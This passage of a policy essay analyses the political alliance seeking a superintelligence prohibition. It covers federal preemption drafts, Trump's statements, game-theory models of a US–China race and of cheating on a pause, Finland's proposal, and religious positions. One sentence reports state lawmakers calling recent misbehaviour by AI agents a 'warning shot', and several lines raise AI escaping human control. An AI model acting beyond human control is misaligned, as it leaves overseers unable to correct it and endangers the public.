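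Opponents of a federal override of state AI laws win if Congress does nothing, and they don't have to agree on which state laws are good. A progressive can defend California's rules for AI developers, and a conservative can defend Tennessee's protection of singers' voices or simply a state's right to decide. In 2015, European governments could likewise each refuse genetically modified maize for their own reasons. A prohibition on superintelligence is harder to achieve because developing it is legal now, and a majority would have to accept the same wording.

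A state can weaken its own AI law under pressure, even if left and right block every attempt in Congress to override state laws. Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

### Where to draw the line

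The cloning alliance had trouble because one laboratory technique had two uses. AI has a similar problem. A company would use much the same chips and training methods to improve an office assistant as to approach superintelligence, and nobody knows exactly when the first becomes the second.

Proposals already differ in what they would restrict. The 2025 Statement would prohibit only superintelligence, while the bill by Sanders and Greg Casar would also pause AI development more generally. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies are concerned with automated AI development, in which AI does the research that improves AI. According to *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine International Viewpoint, many local campaigners mainly oppose data centres, which raise electricity prices and use a lot of water. A conservative who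 fears superintelligence might still want the data centres, or want the army to have the best AI that a ban on superintelligence would allow.

This disagreement should damage the alliance less than the one over research cloning did. Abortion opponents thought that a law banning only the cloning of babies was worse than no law. Hardly anyone in the present alliance has a comparable reason to reject a law that bans only superintelligence. Those who want broader restrictions could vote for it and keep campaigning.

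The alliance is probably holding if Republicans and Democrats who want a prohibition sponsor one bill with one definition, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a system. If they sponsor rival bills and each group votes against the other's, they will be repeating what happened with cloning in 2002.

### The price of a federal law

A compromise is more dangerous to the alliance. The campaign to label genetically modified food split when Congress offered a weak national label in exchange for overriding Vermont's, and Congress has been considering a similar exchange for AI.

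In June 2026 the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

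Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act covers less. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. A parents' group could accept this bill without losing anything it had won, but groups worried about superintelligence could not, because those three areas are central to their state campaigns. In September, the sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on advanced AI described recent misbehaviour by AI agents as "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

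On 19 November, after Democrats had won the midterm elections, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep stronger ones. That would remove the main reason for the alliance to split, although Congress would have to say who decides whether a state's law is stronger. It would also remove much of what AI companies want from a federal law, which makes the proposal harder to pass.

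The companies are also offering a compromise. The employees' letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not ask for a stop or a pause. OpenAI wants an international organisation that could slow development "when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. These requests may well be sincere, but a power to slow development does little for the alliance if nobody has to use it, much as a digital code on a food packet does little for a shopper who never scans it.

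If the alliance splits this way, one organisation that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration will endorse a federal bill while another asks its members to oppose it.

### Trump, the midterms and campaign money

An administration's support usually matters more than a long list of allies, so Republican opponents of superintelligence have a problem if Trump disagrees with them. His position has been hard to follow.

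On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT" and called AI risk a "HOAX". Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

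The right divided over the September posts. Nicastro writes that congressional Republicans and the Pentagon repeated Trump's message, and that some of his supporters blamed worries about AI on effective altruism, a charitable movement with many followers in AI safety. Bannon still appeared with Sanders that week. Activists can do this more easily than members of Congress, who may need Trump's support in a primary. By contrast, the conservatives who backed the Violence Against Women Act were mainly legislators, who could vote for it.

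Campaign donors are funding both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political funds backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules. Each group has separate funds for Republicans and Democrats, so a candidate can take the money without appearing to help the other party. But Anthropic's money has become awkward for the alliance now that many alliance members have signed a statement against the company.

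*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, although AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Democrats will still need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, and a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. If they use their stronger position to add union rights and civil-rights rules to a superintelligence bill, Republicans who dislike those additions will have a respectable reason to side with Trump.

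The number of Republican co-sponsors is the best public measure of party loyalty on this issue, and it is most informative just after Trump has attacked a bill.

### China and the case for racing

Five countries left the landmine treaty because they feared a neighbour that had never joined it. Opponents of an AI moratorium similarly argue that if the United States stops and China doesn't, China will get the economic and military benefits first. Nicastro calls "beat China" the administration's "master rationale".

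Two papers from 2026 use game theory to examine this argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that must each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a country's chance of getting superintelligence first, but a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both. The choice depends mainly on how bad that catastrophe is compared with the benefit of winning safely.

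The paper's formulas give three results when the two countries are equally advanced, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible.

- If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, each country races whatever the other does.
- If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does.
- In between, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.

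Someone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would put the harm far above 1.6, so the argument that racing is always in a country's interest fails. If the loser would still get 30% of the benefits, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. But the thresholds change when one country is well ahead. The leader then has more reason to pause, while the country behind may see its only chance to overtake.

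The model may make a moratorium look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that pausing removes the danger completely. Governments' beliefs about the size of the danger also matter in practice. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, argue that governments are becoming more worried, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The paper acknowledges that the four-year election cycle can lead an American government to act against the country's long-term interest.

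*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines what would happen after two countries agreed to pause. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress had come from learning from the leader, and there is less and less left to learn.

But both countries keep installing computer chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later a country starts cheating, the faster it can work. It would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it started after one year of pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The other country then has less time to discover the secret project and respond, so inspections have to be more intensive and cost more.

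In Gan's example, the inspections are worth their cost for the first 18.9 months. By then, the follower could catch up in about 6.9 months. Halving the cost would extend the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it would mean the agreement wasn't worth starting. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even on the first day, which is already too fast for these inspections.

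Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. That direction implies that a pause would be easier to keep if it also limited new chips, and that governments may have to trust each other more over time just to keep an agreement going. The landmine ban was much easier in this respect, because a country that secretly stored some mines would hardly have threatened the survival of the others.

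Some conservatives could therefore leave the American alliance without changing their minds about superintelligence. Someone who supports a pause only while China is also pausing has to reconsider at every rumour of a secret Chinese project. The warning sign would be Republican supporters asking for a clause that ends the prohibition automatically if China refuses inspections. Such a clause might win votes at first but destroy the prohibition later, as the landmine treaty's withdrawal clause did in countries bordering Russia.

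### Finland's mines and Finland's AI proposal

In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, jointly published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify them, and bring governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not ask for a pause or a prohibition.

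The Finnish website lists leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later. The United States and China are not among them. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported that Finland also joined a meeting in Paris on 9 November, where governments and AI companies promised to test powerful models and share warnings. The stated aim of the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption".

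Between these two events, the Finnish army said it wanted a million landmines. Nine days later, Stubb and Støre met online with leaders from 29 countries to discuss controlling AI (Zaghloul 2026, *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*). Zaghloul argues that the two policies follow from the same view of security. Finland gave up mines under a treaty that Russia never joined, and regretted it, so it has good reason to want AI rules that apply to everyone.

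That defence is fair, but the same reasoning undermines the AI proposal. If Finland may leave a treaty because its most dangerous neighbour stayed out, any country may leave an AI agreement that the United States or China has not joined. Estonia and Latvia also left the landmine treaty and signed the AI appeal. Finland has much less to lose from limits on advanced AI than the countries whose companies are building it.

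### Where the older cases are a poor guide

People already use AI at work and at home, so a law that made existing products worse would annoy them. Opponents of human cloning didn't have this problem, because cloned babies had no customers. American campaigners against modified crops had a similar one, since farmers were already growing them. A ban on superintelligence alone would avoid most of this problem, because nobody uses it yet, but investors who have paid for future systems would still fight it. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms.

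A prohibition would be easier to enforce on advanced AI than on landmines, at least inside one country, because only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, whereas ordinary Finnish machine shops could make landmines. Staff at the AI companies, unlike those at the cloning companies, also give the alliance some of its best arguments. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A senior safety researcher there agreed, and put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10%.

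Speed is probably the most important difference. Governments spent more than three years failing to write a cloning treaty, and even the landmine treaty took 14 months from Canada's challenge to the signing. AI can change a great deal in either period, so a slow alliance's definition of superintelligence may be out of date before Congress votes. But an accident could win over reluctant legislators within weeks, which decades of argument about genetically modified crops never did.

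### Predictions to the end of 2028

These predictions are judgements based on a small number of cases.

- **An override with no new safety rules.** Left and right will block it in Congress again. A signed law would prove this wrong. Confidence is high.
- **An override combined with audits.** If the bill cancels stronger state laws, organisations that signed the Declaration will publicly take opposite sides. If they nearly all take the same side, the comparison with crop labels has failed. Confidence is moderate.
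- **A prohibition that Trump opposes.** If the Senate votes on it, fewer than ten Republicans will support it. Ten or more would mean that the alliance is stronger than party loyalty. Confidence is fairly high.
- **A limit that Trump supports.** Most Republicans in Congress will support it too, and some progressive groups will reject it as too weak. Continued opposition from most Republicans would prove this wrong. Confidence is moderate.
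- **A pause agreed with China.** If American officials then report a secret Chinese project, most Republicans who had supported the pause will ask to end it within three months. If they ask for tougher inspections instead, the landmine exits were a bad guide. Confidence is low, because no such pause has ever existed.

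## Will religious and secular opponents of superintelligence stay together?

Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who both want superintelligence prohibited, spoke at a private meeting in Rome on 30 October 2026, and Pope Leo XIV addressed the participants the same day. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the meeting with the Vatican's bioethics think tank, the Pontifical Academy for Life, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). Leo made five points about AI but did not ask for a prohibition on superintelligence.

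### Catholic teaching

Pope Leo has made technology a priority since his election in May 2025. A year later he devoted his first encyclical, a letter of authoritative teaching, to AI. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* describes the text, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). Leo explained that by "disarm" he meant "preventing it from dominating humanity", freeing it from monopolies and opening it to debate. He was not calling for AI to be abolished, and the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* stresses that he does not oppose technological progress.

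The October address covers his views more briefly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who attended, reproduces its main points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

- The future of AI is not predetermined, and people can "when necessary, reject its applications".
- Machines are tools and should not have rights or legal personhood.
- Humans must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.
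- Everyone should share the benefits, especially people in need.
- The world needs international institutions that can set standards, supervise AI independently and hold people accountable.

Under the first point, Leo added that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This is close to the reasoning of the 2025 Statement, which Leo's adviser Paolo Benanti signed. But Leo asked governments to ban only lethal autonomous weapons. *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026) reports that he had been talking about a pause long before the American argument over one in September. Later that month he told reporters that he was not "in panic mode" about a catastrophe, but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*).

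Some of Pope Leo XIV's other objections have little to do with losing control of AI. In August he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family (Gioino 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*).

### Baptists, evangelicals, Jews and Muslims

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution on AI in 2023. Its delegates declared that "God alone has the power to create life" but also saw "unprecedented opportunities for advancement", according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. They asked for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing AI, which assumes that somebody will develop it. Such resolutions are not binding, but they indicate what most Southern Baptists think at the time, according to The Christian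 Post's *So Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023). At the 2026 meeting, delegates affirmed the importance of going to church in person as technology spreads, Baptist Messenger (2026) reported.

In 2019, a group of evangelical leaders had published a fuller set of principles. They welcomed medical advances from AI as a gift of God's grace, denied that any machine could have a human being's worth, and rejected using medical AI to improve or complete human nature. More recently, some evangelicals have taken up the safety researchers' argument. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026), the evangelical writer Russell Moore wrote that heads of leading AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control, and asked why no one cares.

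No single authority speaks for Jews or for Muslims, but in January 2023 a member of Israel's Chief Rabbinate council and the Muslim scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah joined the Vatican in endorsing the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft and IBM had signed it in 2020. The signatories promised transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. A company could keep all these promises while trying to build superintelligence.

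### What if the machine were safe?

Secular opponents of superintelligence mainly fear that it will kill everyone, take people's jobs, or give a few companies or governments too much power. Pope Leo XIV shares the last two concerns. He chose his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, who defended workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution.

If a laboratory proved that its superintelligence would always obey its owners, people who feared only extinction would no longer object. Many safety researchers would welcome such a machine, hoping it would end disease and poverty. A union member could still lose a job to it. Someone worried about concentrated power might fear it more, because its owners could rely on it completely. A church that opposes machines replacing friends, parents or pastors would still object.

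The deepest disagreement is between people who object only to uncontrolled superintelligence and people who would also object to a controlled one. Both sides include religious and secular people. A Baptist who sees carefully developed AI as an opportunity may agree more with a safety researcher than with the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who called the whole project "immoral" when he signed the Statement.

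This disagreement will matter in practice only if scientists announce such a proof, which could meet the first of the Statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition. *Religion, the constitutional tradition, and AI alignment* (2026), by the legal scholar Anna Su, gives a reason to expect trouble then. Su argues that AI researchers face an old theological problem, how to bind a powerful being to be good. She recalls a workshop where the ideal superintelligence was a bodhisattva, a being of boundless wisdom who acts only for the welfare of others. Drawing on two writers on religion and technology, she warns that movements expecting salvation tend to bypass institutions and that technical insiders tend to claim the right to interpret.

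A bishop could accept the scientists' judgement that a machine was controllable and still deny that this made it good to build. The Statement's second condition, "strong public buy-in", partly provides for this by giving religious people a say as members of the public.

### Lighthaven and human enhancement

The three-day meeting on embryo editing in Berkeley in June 2025 took place at Lighthaven. Undark describes the venue as a home base for the rationalists, a community organised largely around LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the danger of AI to humanity. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has ties to the community, co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, the non-profit that organised the meeting. Participants discussed editing embryos, choosing among them, and what life is like for exceptionally gifted children. The physicist Stephen Hsu, co-founder of an embryo-testing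 company, predicted that historians would highlight the meeting when studying how "humans seized control of their own evolution as a species".

Some secular opponents see human enhancement as the alternative to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that making people more intelligent would be a safer way to solve humanity's hardest problems than building machines smarter than people. Many religious opponents, however, see both as attempts to replace humanity as it is. Jerry Falwell and Jim Wallis both opposed heritable enhancement in 1983. The National Catholic Bioethics Center places Leo's encyclical in a recent series of Catholic warnings about transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits.

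Editing embryos would also bring the dispute over abortion into the alliance. Researchers have to create and discard embryos to develop the technique, and Catholics oppose this for the same reason they opposed research cloning. A bill that limits training AI systems doesn't involve embryos, so allies can campaign for it together without discussing their disagreement about them.

The link to Lighthaven is real but easy to exaggerate, because a venue does not endorse every meeting it hosts and the unions and parents' groups in the alliance have no stake in embryo editing. Trouble is most likely if the embryo-editing companies ask Congress to drop Aderholt's rider while it is considering an AI bill. If a well-known opponent of superintelligence then testified for the companies, religious groups would have to explain to their members why they were working with that person. Nancy Whittier found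 that this kind of embarrassment kept feminists and conservatives apart in the 1980s.

### Could AI systems deserve protection?

The alliance agrees that AI should not have legal personhood. Leo gave two reasons in October: AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain, and giving them rights could obscure human responsibility, leaving injured people to "confront a faceless entity". A secular lawyer could accept the second reason without deciding whether AI has feelings, since a company could hide behind a legally independent machine either way.

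The first reason may become harder to share. Some secular philosophers think future AI systems might be able to suffer, and in 2024 Anthropic hired a researcher to study the welfare of its models. Religious tradition has an older but awkward precedent in the Babylonian Talmud, where the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer, and returns him to dust. Unlike Rava's man, today's chatbots can answer. Later rabbis debated whether such a creature could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer, and a leading authority ruled that it could not.

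The belief that machines might suffer can be one more reason to oppose superintelligence, and it does not have to divide the alliance. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a ban until 2050 on research that risked creating conscious machines, because he feared they would suffer on a huge scale. A Catholic who thinks machines can never feel anything could support the same ban for other reasons.

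Harder questions about AI systems that already exist would come later. One member might want a law against mistreating them, while another might think such a law insulted human beings. But most countries punish cruelty to animals without treating animals as persons, and many religious people support those laws. The alliance could probably agree on something similar, or leave the subject out of its bills.

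### Cures

Medicine threatens the alliance more than enhancement or AI welfare does, because patients' groups were among the strongest opponents of the cloning ban in 2002. AI companies are promising more than the cloning researchers did. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. People with a fatal disease who believe him could reasonably conclude that they would die because of a moratorium.

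Religious members of the alliance might drop their opposition first. The Catholic Church opposed research cloning to protect embryos, and it has no comparable objection to a drug discovered by AI. In his *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2025), sent to a Vatican congress on AI and medicine in November 2025, Leo acknowledged the great benefits of medical technology and asked doctors and scientists to put the person first, according to InfoVaticana's *Leo XIV warns about the risk of “forgetting what is truly human”* (2025). In his October address, he said people should share the benefits of innovation, including care.

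People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone could not accept a medical exemption, because in their view a superintelligence built to cure cancer would be as dangerous as any other. In 2002, by contrast, the firmest opponents of research cloning were religious, though Orthodox Jewish organisations in the United States supported the research.

Opponents of superintelligence can reasonably reply to patients that doctors and researchers could keep using AI systems built for narrower tasks. That reply is more convincing if the law prohibits only superintelligence, which would leave today's medical AI alone. The broader pause that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed might delay improvements to it. A clear exception for narrow medical systems would protect the alliance better than arguing about whether Amodei is right.

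### No equivalent of abortion

None of these disputes has so far divided opponents of superintelligence the way abortion divided opponents of cloning. Opponents of cloning disagreed about embryos, which Congress was trying to regulate, whereas Catholics and secular progressives can define superintelligence without mentioning embryos.

Party loyalty is more likely to cause trouble, and it would divide religious people from each other. Leo and Trump have quarrelled over the pope's opposition to the war in Iran. Vice President JD Vance is a Catholic convert who is close to the technology investor Peter Thiel. Before the encyclical came out, Vance said it would certainly have some influence and that he would "probably agree with" parts of it, according to TribLive's *Pope says AI should be disarmed to avoid dominating humanity*. A Catholic Republican can admire the encyclical and still follow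 the president on a particular bill.

Secular campaigners have welcomed Leo's support, sometimes more eagerly than his words justify. In *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, the campaign group PauseAI used the encyclical to ask readers to demand a pause and sign the Statement on superintelligence. But Leo had said that disarming AI did not mean rejecting it. If campaigners named him as a supporter of prohibition, they would repeat National Right to Life's mistake with Friends of the Earth.

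### Cooperation with the laboratories

The common ground between religious and secular people extends to AI companies. The Catholic bioethicist Charles Camosy argues in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (2026) that transhumanism has a foothold in the industry, but many people at the laboratories share the Church's "pro-human vision". If he is right, believers can work with secular technologists without compromising their faith. But these technologists are building advanced AI, so the shared vision also gives churches a reason to work with the companies instead of trying to stop them.

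Catholic News Service reported that the Vatican has been talking to technology companies for nearly a decade. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical on 25 May 2026. He asked for critics who would tell the laboratories when they were failing, and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Leo thanked Olah in his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026) that day and accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak". Other Catholics want to shape AI by working in the field, and a speaker quoted by Catholic News Agency (2025) called it "critical" that people of faith do so.

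A church can work with a company and still criticise it, and Olah asked for criticism. Churches also have less reason to accept a weak deal than the organic food companies did in 2016, because they have no product to protect. But advisers usually end up discussing how a company should do something rather than whether it should. The November statement against Anthropic may also make the Vatican's friendliness towards the company awkward.

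Churches seem more likely to leave the campaign for a prohibition because their demands are met than because they quarrel with secular allies. Pope Leo's most urgent request was for international institutions with independent oversight, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for an international body of some kind. Governments could create one that satisfied the Vatican and still let companies build superintelligence under supervision.

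### What to watch for by the end of 2028

These predictions are judgements, and each applies only if the event in the first column happens.

| If this happens | Expected result | What would show the prediction was wrong | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments create an international AI body that cannot prohibit superintelligence | The Vatican welcomes it, while groups focused on extinction call it inadequate | The Vatican also demands a prohibition | Fairly high |
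| Most leading AI scientists say that superintelligence can be made safe | Safety researchers divide, and several prominent religious signers still oppose building it | Nearly all the religious signers drop their opposition | Fairly high |
| A large patients' organisation asks to exempt medical research from a prohibition | Some Catholic bodies accept an exemption that groups focused on extinction reject | Both groups take the same position | Moderate to low |
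| A well-known opponent of superintelligence publicly backs repeal of the gene-editing rider | Religious allies criticise that person, but few withdraw their signatures | At least three large religious groups leave the alliance over it | Moderate |
| A legislature considers legal personhood for AI | Religious and secular members oppose it together | A major member organisation supports it | High |
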